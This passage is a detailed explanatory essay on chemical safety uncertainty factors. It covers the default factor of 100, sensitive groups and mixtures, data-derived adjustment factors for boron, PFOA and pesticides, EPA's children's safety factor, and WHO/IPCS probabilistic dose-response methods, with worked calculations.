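Martin and colleagues do not claim to know whether these biases together make the defaults look better or worse than they are, so the 15 to 20% is a rough figure. It is still enough to undermine the idea that a factor of 100 covers the worst case. Renwick, who split the factor into its parts, had himself described it as adequate rather than worst-case.

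### Newborns, slow metabolisers and mixtures

Most measurements of how people differ come from healthy adult volunteers, because researchers cannot ethically test chemicals on babies or the seriously ill. Martin and colleagues reviewed the evidence on people outside that group, which for newborns comes mainly from medicines. In data on 44 drugs, 70% of premature babies in their first week had a half-life (the time the body takes to clear half of a dose) more than 3.2 times the adult average, which exceeds the default allowance for differences in clearance. The share was about 26% for full-term babies in their first week, 27% from then until two months, and zero from two months to 18 years.

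So the problem is concentrated in the first weeks of life, when the liver and kidneys are immature. Children are not always more sensitive than adults. In a review of rodent cancer studies, younger animals were more susceptible in 37% and older animals in 53%.

Genetic differences can be larger. Some people inherit a liver enzyme that barely works. Protecting 99% of them would require a factor of up to 26 for chemicals that one common enzyme breaks down, and up to 52 for chemicals that another breaks down. The default is 3.2. The larger factors are probably higher than needed in many cases, because the body can often get rid of a chemical by a second route. Models that include the other routes gave a factor of 3.4 for the pesticide parathion and 26 for the blood thinner warfarin, though the first protects 95% of people and the second 99%.

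Inherited differences of this kind also undermine the statistics. If most people clear a chemical quickly and a minority clear it very slowly, the distribution of sensitivity has two peaks. A lognormal curve fitted to volunteers who are all fast clearers is then almost useless for estimating the sensitivity of the slow ones.

Whether a default factor looks protective enough can depend on what researchers measure. *Strain and Sex Variability in Liver, Kidney and Lung Levels* (2025) examines butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber. Among exposed people, one chemical marker of butadiene in the body varied more than tenfold and another only about threefold, and the study suggests that a factor of 10 "may be marginally protective". The corresponding factors in earlier experiments on genetically varied mice ranged from about 2 to 7.5. The markers show how the body processes butadiene,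 not how many people it harms, so this is weak evidence for or against the default factor.

If a mixture contains 100 chemicals that act independently and each harms 0.01% of people, together they harm almost 1%. Independent action is the optimistic assumption, because it implies that chemicals with no effect alone have no effect together. Martin and colleagues found no demonstration that it holds in mammals. The evidence better fits dose addition, where chemicals behave like diluted versions of one another and several harmless doses can add up to a harmful one. Martin and colleagues wanted regulators to consider an extra margin for every chemical until more is known about what people are exposed to.

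### Conservative relative to what

Much of this disagreement comes from people measuring the same factors against different goals. Dourson and Stara's 92% has a protection goal built into it, because they asked whether a factor of 10 would cut deaths from half the rats to about 1 in 750. For a chemical with a slope of 3, a factor of 10 does exactly that. If the goal were 1 in 100,000, which is about 4.26 standard deviations from the middle, the same chemical would need

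10^(4.26 ÷ 3) ≈ 26

A factor that was just large enough is now too small, even though neither the chemical nor the data has changed. Gaylor and Kodell's 95% has a different limitation. It is the share of chemicals for which the total factor is large enough, and it doesn't measure how many people the other 5% would harm.

In 2002, Hattis, Baird and Goble proposed a goal that sets both numbers. According to Martin and colleagues, the reference dose would be the daily dose expected, with 95% confidence, to cause a minimal harmful effect in fewer than 1 in 100,000 people beyond the background rate, in a general population of mixed ages and both sexes. An alternative sets the goal at fewer than 1 in 1,000 within an identifiable sensitive group. Hattis and his colleagues called their proposal a "straw man", meaning a draft for others to attack, and Martin and colleagues found no legally binding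 equivalent.

By that standard, the factor of 10 for differences among people looks too small. Hattis and colleagues estimated how many people would still respond at a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of them. The estimate was nearly 8 in 100,000 for a typical chemical and at most about 2 in 1,000 for 95% of chemicals. That upper figure is 200 times the goal. Renwick and a colleague used a different method and estimated that a factor of 10 would fail to protect about 16 in 100,000 healthy adults. Someone willing to accept 1 in 1,000 for a typical chemical could consider the factor generous based on the same estimates.

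No one can check directly whether existing limits meet the stricter goal. An animal study that can barely detect an effect in 10% of animals would have to support a claim about an effect 10,000 times rarer. Many dose-response curves fit the observed results equally well but diverge enormously at low doses. Justifying a limit therefore requires assumptions about the shape of the curve, which is one reason people who agree about the data can still disagree about whether the limit is safe.

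Pressure to raise the factor has continued. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility* (2023) recommends that EPA increase its default for differences among people from 10 to at least 42, unless it has robust data on the chemical. The figure of 42 comes from an IPCS estimate that also rests mainly on healthy adults. Adopting it would cut the affected limits roughly fourfold. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* keeps the default of 100.

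## When data may replace a default factor

Toxicologists' measurements for a particular chemical can replace a default factor if they are good enough. US regulators and their advisers have argued for thirty years about how good the measurements must be and who has to prove that they are. The answer affects whether companies think better studies are worth paying for.

### Replacing one part at a time

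WHO's *Chemical-Specific Adjustment Factors for Interspecies Differences and Human Variability* (2005), the main international guidance, explains how to replace any of the four toxicokinetic and toxicodynamic parts of the factor of 100 with a calculated number, called a chemical-specific adjustment factor. Toxicokinetics ends and toxicodynamics begins where the chemical reaches the organ it harms, so measurements of the chemical in blood can replace only a toxicokinetic part.

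For the step from animals to people, the assessor compares averages. If the same dose per kilogram leaves, on average, three times as much of the chemical in human blood as in rat blood, the kinetic factor is 3. Groups of five subjects are normally enough for this comparison, according to *Evolution of chemical-specific adjustment factors (CSAF) based on recent international experience* (2017), a review by experts from a WHO network.

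Differences among people are harder to handle, because the assessor needs the whole distribution and then has to choose a percentile from it. WHO gives the 90th, 95th and 97.5th percentiles as examples and calls the choice a policy decision, which may depend on how severe the effect is. Suppose blood levels follow a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is 3 times the median. The 90th and 97.5th percentiles are then about 2.4 and 3.7 times the median. The default factor is 3.2, so the same data can lower or raise it depending on which percentile the assessor chooses.

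The assessor also has to know whether the chemical itself or one of its breakdown products does the damage, and the measurements have to relate to the critical effect at relevant doses. When the factor for one effect is lowered, a different effect may then set the overall limit. Suppose a chemical harms the liver with a NOAEL of 10 mg/kg/day and the kidneys with a NOAEL of 20. A factor of 100 for both gives limits of 0.1 for the liver and 0.2 for the kidneys, so the overall limit is 0.1. If new data cut the liver factor to 40, the liver limit rises to 0.25, but the overall limit rises only to 0.2, because the kidneys now set it.

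EPA published its own version, *Guidance for Applying Quantitative Data to Develop Data-Derived Extrapolation Factors* (2014), after public comment and outside peer review. Its principles are much the same, but EPA's term is broader because it also covers factors calculated for a class of similar chemicals.

Regulators rarely replace a default factor with data. The 2017 review found more than 100 adjustment factors that had been adopted or proposed, but only 34 came from regulatory agencies. None of the 34 replaced the default for how much organ sensitivity differs between people, because toxicologists rarely have data on that.

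### Boron

EPA's *Boron and Compounds* (2004) shows a complete calculation. When pregnant rats ate boric acid, their fetuses weighed less. EPA fitted a curve to data from two studies, found the dose that lowered average fetal weight by 5%, and used the lower confidence bound on that dose, 10.3 mg of boron per kilogram per day, as the starting dose.

Boron is an unusually easy case. The body doesn't break it down and gets rid of almost all of it in urine, so how fast the kidneys work tells toxicologists most of what they need to know about kinetics. Pregnant rats weighing 0.303 kg on average cleared boron from 1.00 millilitre of blood a minute, and pregnant women weighing 67.6 kg cleared it from 66.1 millilitres. Per kilogram, the rats were more than three times as fast. With a small correction for the share of swallowed boron that people and rats absorb (92% and 95%), the kinetic factor for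 the step from rats to people is

(1.00 ÷ 0.303) ÷ (66.1 ÷ 67.6) × (0.92 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.3

For differences among people, EPA used the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. In three studies of healthy pregnant women this averaged 161.5 millilitres a minute, and three standard deviations below the average was 85.8:

161.5 ÷ 85.8 ≈ 1.9

EPA rounded this up to 2.0. The earlier method that it adapted used two standard deviations, which would have given about 1.5.

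EPA had no adequate data on toxicodynamics, so it kept its default of 3.16 for both of those parts. The total is

3.3 × 3.16 × 2.0 × 3.16 ≈ 66

and the reference dose is 10.3 ÷ 66 ≈ 0.16 mg/kg/day, which EPA rounded to 0.2. The usual 100 would have given 0.10. The data therefore raised the limit by about half, although rounding makes it look like a doubling.

Nearly all of that change comes from the 2.0, which is debatable. EPA particularly wanted to protect women with weak kidneys, including the 3 to 5% of pregnant women who develop pre-eclampsia. In a small group of women with pre-eclampsia, the average measured filtration rate was 128, with a standard deviation of 33. A factor of 2.0 covers rates down to about 81. If those measurements follow a bell curve, about 8% of women with pre-eclampsia fall below that, whereas the default of 3.16 would have left out about 1%. EPA set these measurements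 aside because it thought they exaggerated how low the rates go, partly through measurement error. EPA may well be right, but the reduction then rests on a judgment about which data to trust for the group most at risk.

The 2017 review reports that Japan's Food Safety Commission considered a similar proposal but kept the default factors for boron, partly because the kinetic data did not come from Asian populations.

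### Data that raise a factor

Replacing a default factor with data does not always lower it. WHO notes that an adjustment factor can be below 1 or far above the default, and regulators have found both. For the solvent 2-butoxyethanol, which destroys red blood cells, Canada's health department used a factor of 0.1 to extrapolate from rats to people, because human cells were much less sensitive than rat cells in the laboratory.

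PFOA and PFOS are the extreme cases in which the default factor is too small. People clear these persistent industrial chemicals far more slowly than laboratory animals do, so the same daily dose builds up to a much higher level in human blood. In 2016, EPA modelled the doses that would produce equal blood levels in animals and people. By the 2017 review's calculation, the animal dose was 189 times the human dose for PFOA and 196 times for PFOS, compared with a default factor of 4. An agency that relied on the default would have set the PFOA limit about 47 times too high from this difference alone.

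Some agencies did come close to that. In 2008, the European Food Safety Authority kept the usual factor of 100 for PFOA and added a factor of 2 for uncertainty about kinetics, which amounts to a kinetic factor of 8. A UK advisory committee followed it in 2009. The committee had seen a provisional US assessment with a much larger factor, but objected that it made too many assumptions that the data could not robustly support. The data did have real gaps, but because the committee demanded good evidence before moving far from the default, it kept a limit that was much too lenient by EPA's later reckoning.

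Agencies also hesitate to use data that would loosen a limit. Canada's health department had used a model that put the kinetic ratio between animals and people at 0.44 for chloroform. When the department set a drinking water limit in 2006, it went back to the default of 4, partly because relying on the model would have raised the limit considerably. It also cited uncertainty about health effects in people. This caution is defensible, but a department that rejects a model because of its result should state that it is making a policy choice.

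### The extra factor for children

The US Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 tries to settle the burden of proof in advance by requiring an extra safety factor of 10 for children. EPA may depart from that factor only on the basis of reliable data, so in principle someone has to show that a pesticide is not especially dangerous to children before EPA can use a smaller factor.

*Children and Pesticides* (2000), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how EPA turned this into working rules. Under its 1997 plan, EPA would apply the full factor of 10 if it lacked complete and reliable data on harm before or after birth, or if the data showed effects of concern. It would apply a factor between 3 and 10 if some data were missing, depending on how much was missing and how worrying the gap was. If the data were sufficient and showed no such effects, it would add no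 extra factor. From 1998, an internal committee recommended a factor for each pesticide, and managers made the final decision.

The factor affected some early decisions. According to an EPA paper, in spring 1997 the agency kept the full factor for one pesticide and refused a request from Texas and other states to use it on cotton in an emergency. In June 2000, after applying the additional factor to chlorpyrifos, then the country's most widely used household pesticide, and adding up exposure from all sources, EPA announced an end to nearly all its household uses. But GAO found that relatively few of the limits EPA had reviewed by April 2000 had changed because of the new requirements. For about 47% of the limits reviewed, manufacturers had given up the use before EPA considered the factor.

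Three counts cover different parts of the record. The first is GAO's. The second is from *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children’s health safety factor*, by Naidenko (2020), who worked for the Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation. The third is from an article by the scholars Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont. *EPA, Pesticides, and Children’s Health*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises that article.

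| Count | Decisions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 105 pesticides, 1996–2000 | An additional factor in 49 (47%), none in 56 |
| Naidenko | 47 pesticides outside the organophosphate group, since 2011 | The full 10 in 5 (11%) |
| Watnick and Beaumont | More than 700 residue limits, 2006–2024 | The full 10 in 15% |

By these figures, EPA now sets aside the full factor of 10 in the large majority of cases, although the law makes it the starting point. The figures don't show a fall from 47% to 15%, because GAO counted any additional factor, which under EPA's rules could be as small as 3, while the two later counts included only the full 10. The counts also use different units, since one pesticide can have a separate residue limit for each crop.

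Whether that breaks the spirit of the law depends on the data behind each decision. If manufacturers have done the required studies on pregnant and young animals and found no special danger, the law permits a smaller factor, and Congress should have expected a low rate. Naidenko thinks the record shows EPA largely ignoring the law. Watnick and Beaumont complain that EPA relies too much on industry-funded studies, often decides without consulting its own experts on children's health, and explains its decisions poorly. The complaint about explanations is the one that has succeeded in court, and unlike the percentages, it can be checked case by case.

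That case, *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2011), concerned the insecticide dichlorvos. An environmental group argued that EPA had not explained why it left out the tenfold factor for some kinds of exposure. The court held that the Act requires an explanation and sent the decision back to EPA, which reconsidered and again rejected the group's objections in *Dichlorvos (DDVP); Order Denying NRDC's Objections on Remand*. Under the presumption, EPA had to give reasons, but it still judged whether those reasons were good enough. According to The Regulatory Review, courts have upheld EPA's technical judgment in most such cases.

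EPA reduced the factor for pyrethroids, a large family of insecticides, in two stages. It divides the default 10 into about 3 for dynamics (how a chemical affects the body) and about 3 for kinetics (how the body absorbs and clears it), according to National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids*. In 2011, EPA decided it understood how pyrethroids affect nerves well enough to reduce the first part to 1. It kept the second because children might clear the chemicals more slowly than adults. In *Newly Available Data to be Incorporated into Pyrethroid Proposed Interim Decisions* (2019), EPA concluded that new data justified reducing the second part to 1 as well. That reduction alone roughly triples the dose EPA considers safe.

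### Who has to prove what

For most chemicals there is no such law, and EPA's advisers have given it differing advice. In 1994 the US National Research Council advised EPA to keep using defaults but state them openly, explain them, and write down what evidence would justify a departure. Without written criteria, outsiders could not tell whether EPA had departed from a default because the science was strong or because someone had pressured it.

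EPA moved the other way in its 2005 guidelines on cancer risk. It told assessors to analyse the data first and use a default only where important information was missing, instead of starting from a default and asking whether data justified leaving it. In 2009 the Council recommended that EPA keep established defaults and adopt an alternative only if it was "clearly superior", meaning that its plausibility clearly exceeded that of the default.

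The difference matters most when data are decent but incomplete, as with the factor of 2.0 for boron. An assessor who starts from the data will probably accept 2.0, because three studies of pregnant women are better evidence about their kidneys than a general-purpose default of 3.16. An assessor applying the 2009 test would have to be satisfied that 2.0 was clearly more plausible than 3.16, which is harder given the measurements from women with pre-eclampsia.

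The best argument for making it easy to depart from defaults is that they are crude, so a direct measurement, even a rather poor one, will often be closer to the truth. A high bar for evidence can also keep out data showing that a default is too lax. People worried about PFOA, for example, should not have wanted regulators to insist on near-certainty before giving up a factor of 4. According to the 2017 review, several agencies said that public health work calls for conservatism. The review responds that limits based on defaults are more uncertain than limits based on data. That is true, but it only partly answers the agencies, because a more uncertain limit can still be the safer one if the default is stricter than most chemicals need.

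Departures should be hard largely because the company seeking one may produce the evidence and choose which studies to submit. Suppose the true gap for a chemical is 10, and each study is equally likely to estimate it at 5 or 20. A regulator who sees every study will get the right answer on average (on a log scale). If the manufacturer runs several studies and submits only those that found 5, the limit will be twice as high as it should be, even though each study was honest and competent. Reviewing the submitted studies more strictly would not reveal the problem. Easy departures also let a company that gains from delay keep offering plausible theories for the agency to examine.

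These arguments mostly concern different situations. The worry about selective evidence applies to data that would loosen a limit, while PFOA shows the harm of demanding strong evidence before tightening one. Requiring less evidence to tighten a limit than to loosen it would address both concerns better than a single test does. It would leave some limits stricter than a best estimate would justify, which is a drawback if the chemical is useful. A duty to report every study, including unfavourable ones, would address selection more directly than any standard of proof.

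In *Developing a Tiered Framework for Extrapolation Modeling*, EPA's pesticide office still calls factors of 10 the standard approach, but it also describes work on replacing them with modelled values.

### Defaults as an incentive

Martin and colleagues argue that precautionary regulation should give companies a reason to produce better data. This worked in the case of boron. EPA had already finished internal and external reviews of its boron assessment when the producer U.S. Borax sent in new kinetic data. EPA rewrote the relevant parts around a data-derived factor and sent them out for another external review.

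A default rewards data in this way only if it is stricter than most true values. If 100 is too small for 15 to 20% of chemicals, as Martin and colleagues estimated, a company with no special knowledge of its chemical has at least an 80% chance that accurate data would support a smaller factor. For a typical chemical, with a total gap of about 15, the limit would rise almost sevenfold. If regulators set the default at 15 instead, accurate data would loosen the limit for only half of companies and tighten it for the rest, so few would voluntarily pay for studies.

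But companies often do know something special about their chemicals. A company that suspects its chemical is among the 15 to 20% does best to keep the default and not test. This kind of incentive therefore produces data mainly on the chemicals that least need testing, and the dangerous exceptions stay unstudied unless a regulator requires the tests or someone else pays for them. US pesticide rules require manufacturers to submit a set of studies whatever the results, so they are better suited to finding these exceptions than a reward alone.

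Incentives also produce little data on a chemical that nobody has much reason to defend. WHO observes that the amount of data on a substance often depends on its economic importance, and that more experiments aren't worth their cost if people's exposure is already far below the limit. A cheap, useful chemical that many small firms make may keep an overly strict limit for decades, because no single firm would earn back the cost of the studies.

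Even a company with plenty to gain needs to believe that the regulator will accept a good result before it invests in research. Six of the eight organisations that formally answered the survey in the 2017 review reported failed attempts to develop or adopt data-derived factors, and mentioned no successes. A strict default gives companies no more reason to do research than a lenient one if there is no realistic way to depart from it. This is a good reason to publish the criteria for a departure in advance, however strict they are, so that a company knows what evidence would count before it pays for a study.

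## Calculating the margin from probability distributions

EPA calculated its factor of 66 for boron by multiplying two measured numbers by two defaults. The result didn't show what share of pregnant women the limit would protect, or how confident EPA could be of protecting them. In 2014 WHO's chemical safety programme published a method that estimates both by replacing each fixed factor with a probability distribution. The current edition is WHO/IPCS's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (dated 2017, published in 2018). *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (2015), by Chiu and Slob, two of the guidance's lead authors, explains the theory in more detail.

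### A dose with a stated meaning

The method estimates the daily dose at which a given fraction of people would suffer an effect of a given size or worse, such as the dose at which 1% of people would lose 5% or more of their red blood cells. The regulator chooses both percentages, which together form the protection goal, and the assessor estimates the dose.

Nobody knows the dose exactly, so the estimate is a range. If the assessor is 90% confident that the dose lies between two values, there is a 5% chance that it lies below the lower one. A regulator who adopts the lower value as the limit therefore has 95% coverage, meaning a 95% chance that the true dose is no lower than the limit.

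People may call a limit "conservative" because its protection goal is demanding or because its coverage is high, meaning that it very probably meets its goal, whatever the goal is. A goal can be demanding because it counts small effects as harm, lets very few people suffer them, or protects a vulnerable group such as people with asthma. A limit can be conservative in one sense but not the other. For example, it might have a 99% chance of keeping the affected share below one person in ten, or a 60% chance of keeping it below one in 100,000. EPA's definition of a reference dose doesn't specify the chance or the share, and neither does an AI company's statement that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

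WHO/IPCS separates coverage from the degree of uncertainty, which is the ratio of the upper end of the range to the lower end. If the range for the true dose is 10 to 250 mg/kg/day, a limit of 10 has 95% coverage, but the true dose could easily be many times higher. The regulator can choose the coverage, but the 25-fold width of the range depends on the evidence.

WHO/IPCS asks assessors to report both ends of the range, even if regulators will use only the cautious end to set limits. Suppose two chemicals have the same worst-case risk, but the best-case risk is much higher for the first. A regulator who saw only the worst cases would treat them alike and miss that the first is the better candidate for immediate action and the second for more research.

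### Three ways to combine the uncertainties

WHO/IPCS works through an example with four uncertain quantities. The ends of each range are its 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Quantity | Low end | High end | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting dose in animals (mg/kg/day) | 100 | 900 | 300 | 3 |
| Factor for body size | 3.68 | 5.49 | 4.5 | 1.22 |
| Factor for other differences between animals and people | 0.33 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
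| Factor from a typical person to the most sensitive 1% | 2.24 | 41.9 | 9.69 | 4.32 |

The simplest approach is to multiply the bounds. The assessor divides the lowest starting dose by all the highest factors, and the highest starting dose by all the lowest:

100 ÷ (5.49 × 3 × 41.9) ≈ 0.14 mg/kg/day

900 ÷ (3.68 × 0.33 × 2.24) ≈ 330 mg/kg/day

The top of this range is more than 2,000 times the bottom. The range is too wide for the same reason that multiplying several cautious defaults gives too large a total. Also, the assessor knows only that the coverage of 0.14 exceeds 95%.

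The second approach treats every quantity as lognormal and independent of the others. The median and spread then follow from the two ends of each range:

median = √(low end × high end)

spread = √(high end ÷ low end)

The assessor divides the median starting dose by the median factors:

300 ÷ (4.5 × 1 × 9.69) ≈ 6.9 mg/kg/day

The spreads combine by the rule for independent lognormal quantities:

log S = √((log 3)² + (log 1.22)² + (log 3)² + (log 4.32)²) ≈ 0.93

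so the combined spread S is about 8.5. Dividing the median by S gives the lower end of the range, and multiplying gives the upper end:

6.9 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 0.81 mg/kg/day

6.9 × 8.5 ≈ 59 mg/kg/day

The limit is almost six times higher than the one from multiplying bounds, and its coverage is known to be 95% if the inputs are right. The calculation fits in a spreadsheet, and WHO/IPCS provides one called APROBA.

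With the same figures, dividing the low end of the starting dose by the traditional factor of 100 gives a limit of 1 mg/kg/day. Under the lognormal assumption, this limit has about a 93% chance of keeping the affected share of the population at or below 1%. Although the factor of 100 wasn't designed to give 95% coverage, it comes close in this case.

The lognormal shortcut is known to misestimate how much people differ in sensitivity. *Recent Probabilistic and Computational Advances in Dose-Response Assessment* (Chiu, 2020) reports that the most sensitive 1% of people are typically about 5.7 times as sensitive as the median person, not 9.69 times as the shortcut implies. The real distribution is lopsided even on a log scale, so a lognormal curve that matches both of its ends gets the middle wrong. This matters little for a cautious limit, which depends on the ends, but it makes the central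 estimate of 6.9 too low.

Full simulation avoids the problem because it can use distributions of any shape, and it can also account for quantities that tend to be large together. Chiu and Slob demonstrate it on a study in which a chemical changed the body weight of rats. A computer repeats the calculation ten million times. Each time, it picks one possible value for the starting dose, one for each difference between rats and people, and one for how widely people vary, then calculates the dose that would change body weight by 5% in the most sensitive 1% of people. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

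The range widens at each step, from about twofold for rats (5.6 to 11 mg/kg/day) to about tenfold for a typical person (0.53 to 5.5) and about 45-fold for the most sensitive 1% of people (0.031 to 1.4). Dividing the rats' lower bound by 100 would give a limit of 0.056, nearly twice the 0.031 needed for 95% coverage.

### "Do we know enough?"

WHO/IPCS suggests that assessors start with a rough analysis and ask after each round whether more work is worthwhile. The answer depends on both the width of the range and how much of the chemical people take in. If the lower end of the range is 0.81 mg/kg/day and people take in 0.001 mg/kg/day, the assessor can stop, even though the upper end is more than 70 times the lower end. If people take in 0.5 mg/kg/day, or if meeting the limit would be very expensive, more work may be worthwhile.

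The calculation also shows which research would help most. In the four-quantity example, the squared logarithms add up to about 0.87. Differences between people contribute 47% of that, the starting dose and the remaining differences between species about 26% each, and body size less than 1%. A perfect animal study that confirmed the median starting dose would raise the limit from 0.81 to about 1.1. Learning exactly how much people vary would raise it to about 1.4 if the median of 9.69 proved correct. Research on body size would hardly change the limit.

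Sometimes the regulator has to decide without the time or money for more work. The analysis then at least records how uncertain the decision was and which data could justify revising it.

### A solvent, step by step

Dry cleaners have used the solvent perchloroethylene for decades. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* (Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues, 2023) calculates an exposure limit for it from a 1995 study of 65 dry-cleaning workers in the Detroit area. Workers who breathed an average of 23.2 parts per million (ppm) on the job scored 6% lower on a test of visual memory than workers who breathed 11.2 ppm.

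The difference in exposure is 12 ppm. The limit has to protect people who breathe the solvent all day, every day, so the researchers scale the difference down for a five-day week and for the share of a day's air that a worker breathes on shift:

12 × 5/7 × 10/20 ≈ 4.3 ppm

That exposure is associated with a 6% drop in the score. If the drop is proportional to exposure, a 5% drop corresponds to about 3.6 ppm, which is the starting point. The spread of this estimate is 1.89, which reflects the statistical error in a small study.

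Because the data come from people with long exposure, the calculation needs no factor for animals or for short studies. The only remaining gap is between a typical person and the most sensitive 1%, with the same median and spread as before:

3.6 ÷ 9.7 ≈ 0.37 ppm

log S = √((log 1.89)² + (log 4.3)²) ≈ 0.69, so S ≈ 4.9

0.37 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 0.08 ppm

At 0.08 ppm, the researchers can be 95% confident that no more than 1 person in 100 would lose 5% or more of their score. If the goal is no more than 1 person in 1,000, the median factor rises to 20.4 and its spread to 7, and the limit falls to about 0.02 ppm. By this calculation, EPA's existing limit of 0.0059 ppm meets even the stricter goal.

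Nielsen and colleagues also ran the calculation as if the study had given only a lowest harmful dose, 4.3 ppm. They divided this by 10 to estimate a harmless dose (the NOAEL), then multiplied by 3 because the dose that causes a 5% effect is typically about three times the NOAEL. These two steps have spreads of 3 and 4.7. The limit for 1 person in 100 was 0.01 ppm, about six times lower than before, although the workers and the protection goal were the same. A little under half of that difference (on a log scale) comes from the wider spread, and the rest comes from a lower central estimate. By this calculation, EPA's limit does not meet the 1-in-1,000 goal, which would need 0.004 ppm.

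The first calculation is better because it uses the evidence in the workers' scores about the size of the effect. But its spread of 1.89 covers only sampling error. The study had no unexposed group, and even the workers with the lowest exposure may have scored below normal for their age. If the solvent does proportionally more damage at low exposures than at high ones, 0.08 ppm is too high. The workers were also adults, and other research links exposure in the womb and early childhood to lasting harm.

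Putting a probability on the harm also lets a regulator weigh it against other harms, which a traditional limit does not. Taking both calculations together and using the cautious end of the range, Nielsen and colleagues estimate that exposure at EPA's limit carries a 0.3 to 1.5 in 1,000 risk of a 5% memory loss. The estimated cancer risk at the same exposure is about 1 in 100,000. These figures don't settle which effect matters more, because cancer is much worse than a slightly lower memory score.

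### The risk that remains at existing limits

Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues (2018) automated the method in *Beyond the RfD* and applied it to 1,464 existing reference doses for 608 chemicals, all derived from animal data. When the goal was to limit the effect to 1 person in 100, most traditional limits were within a factor of ten of the limit that gives 95% coverage.

A factor of ten still matters for how many people are at risk. Chiu and colleagues found that the upper 95% confidence bound on the share of people affected at the traditional limit was frequently several percent. Nielsen and colleagues summarise the same results more mildly, reporting that most of the limits carry a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, some carry less than 1 in 10,000, and the worst reaches 62%. Chiu and colleagues' wording deserves more weight, but in both accounts, limits that seem similar protect people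 very unequally.

These figures are cautious upper bounds for people who take in the full reference dose every day. Most people may take in far less, so the figures don't mean that chemicals are harming several percent of the population. The effects also range from small changes in blood chemistry to death, so a 3% risk might be tolerable for some effects, such as a slightly heavier liver, but plainly not for death.

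The largest source of uncertainty was the lack of benchmark doses, followed by uncertainty about how much people vary. Some of the uncertainty from missing benchmark doses would be cheap to reduce, since fitting a curve to an existing study costs much less than running a new one, if someone kept the data. In Chiu's 2020 slides, the range is typically about 50-fold wide for a benchmark dose from a long study, 100-fold for a NOAEL from a long study, and 400-fold for a short study that found harm at every dose.

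According to the slides, the default factor of 10 for differences among people is large enough for about 90% of chemicals if the goal is to protect all but the most sensitive 5% of people, but for only about 70% if the goal is to protect all but the most sensitive 1%.

### Choices that the distributions leave out

The method starts after the assessor has picked a study and an effect. Chiu and Slob acknowledge that they don't know how to quantify the uncertainty in that choice, so they keep the traditional practice of using the most sensitive result. A chemical with thirty studies will tend to get a stricter limit than an equally toxic one with three, because the lowest of thirty results is usually lower than the lowest of three. The stated 95% coverage doesn't account for this difference.

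The dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings, shows how much a safety limit can depend on which health effect it is based on. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable intake of 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment proposed 200 nanograms, a thousand times more. The European agency had based its limit on a change in the immune cells of mice, which the German institute did not accept as evidence of harm to people. The institute also used probabilistic methods to quantify the uncertainties behind its own figure, but these methods are unlikely to explain most of the gap. In the comparison by Chiu and colleagues, switching from default factors to distributions usually changed a limit by less than a factor of ten, which would leave at least a hundredfold difference due to other causes.

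A similar problem arises with the shape of the dose-response curve. Chiu and Slob analysed stomach tumours in mice under two assumptions. Under the first, each animal has its own threshold dose and develops a tumour if it receives more than that. Under the second, a higher dose raises every animal's chance of a tumour, and which animals get one is random. A single experiment can't distinguish between these assumptions. The table gives the limit with 95% coverage under each.

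| Share of people who develop tumours | Individual thresholds (mg/kg/day) | Chance (mg/kg/day) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.011 | 0.0062 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0012 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 0.00018 | 7 |

The choice between the two barely matters next to the other uncertainties when the target risk is 1 in 100, but it changes the limit sevenfold when the target is 1 in 10,000. The calculated limit therefore deserves less trust when the target risk is very low.

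### Cooke's objection and the assumption of independence

*Conundrums with Uncertainty Factors* (Cooke, 2010) makes a more basic objection. Treating the factors as uncertain ratios means assuming, for example, that the ratio between animals and people is the same for short and long exposure. Suppose a chemical harms rats at 100 mg/kg/day in a short study and at 50 in a long one, and harms people at 20 after short exposure. If the ratio between rats and people is always 5, these three doses determine that the chemical harms people at exactly 10 after long exposure.

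Real chemicals don't fit these assumptions exactly. Cooke shows that assumptions of this kind, together with independence between the factors, force an exact relationship among quantities that are supposed to be uncertain, so the calculation describes the uncertainty in a situation that has zero probability of occurring. This also undermines the studies that used such calculations to argue that the default factors are overprotective. Cooke proposes replacing the factors with regression models, or with Bayesian networks that represent how the quantities depend on one another.

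The objection seems strongest against general claims about the whole system of factors, which need the same distributions to hold along every path from an animal study to people. It is weaker against a single calculation, because an assessor with a short rat study can estimate the long-term dose first in rats and then in people. This calculation doesn't use the short-term dose in people, so the forced relationship never arises. The assessor still needs to know how rats and people compare under long exposure, and data from short exposure may be a poor guide to that.

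Goble and Hattis replied in the same issue of the journal with *Are Conundrums with Uncertainty Factors an Obstacle* (2010). Hattis later helped write the WHO guidance, which kept the probabilistic interpretation that Cooke had criticised.

The error from assuming that the uncertain quantities are independent does not look negligible, although WHO/IPCS describes it that way and considers the assumption reasonable. If the errors in the four-quantity example all tended to push the limit the same way, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined spread would rise from 8.5 to about 23 and the limit would fall from 0.81 to about 0.3 mg/kg/day. In the solvent example, with only two uncertain quantities, the same correlation would lower the limit from 0.08 to about 0.06 ppm. The error is therefore much larger for long chains of extrapolation than for short ones. There is no particular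 reason to expect a correlation as high as 0.5, but assessors could easily report the result with and without a correlation.

The distributions also rest on limited data. The distribution for differences among people comes from 37 datasets on how the body handles a chemical and 26 on how it responds, mostly from drug trials in healthy adults. Nielsen and colleagues think it understates how much the whole population varies. If they are right, a limit with a stated coverage of 95% actually covers less than that. WHO/IPCS itself warns that the results should not be considered exact.

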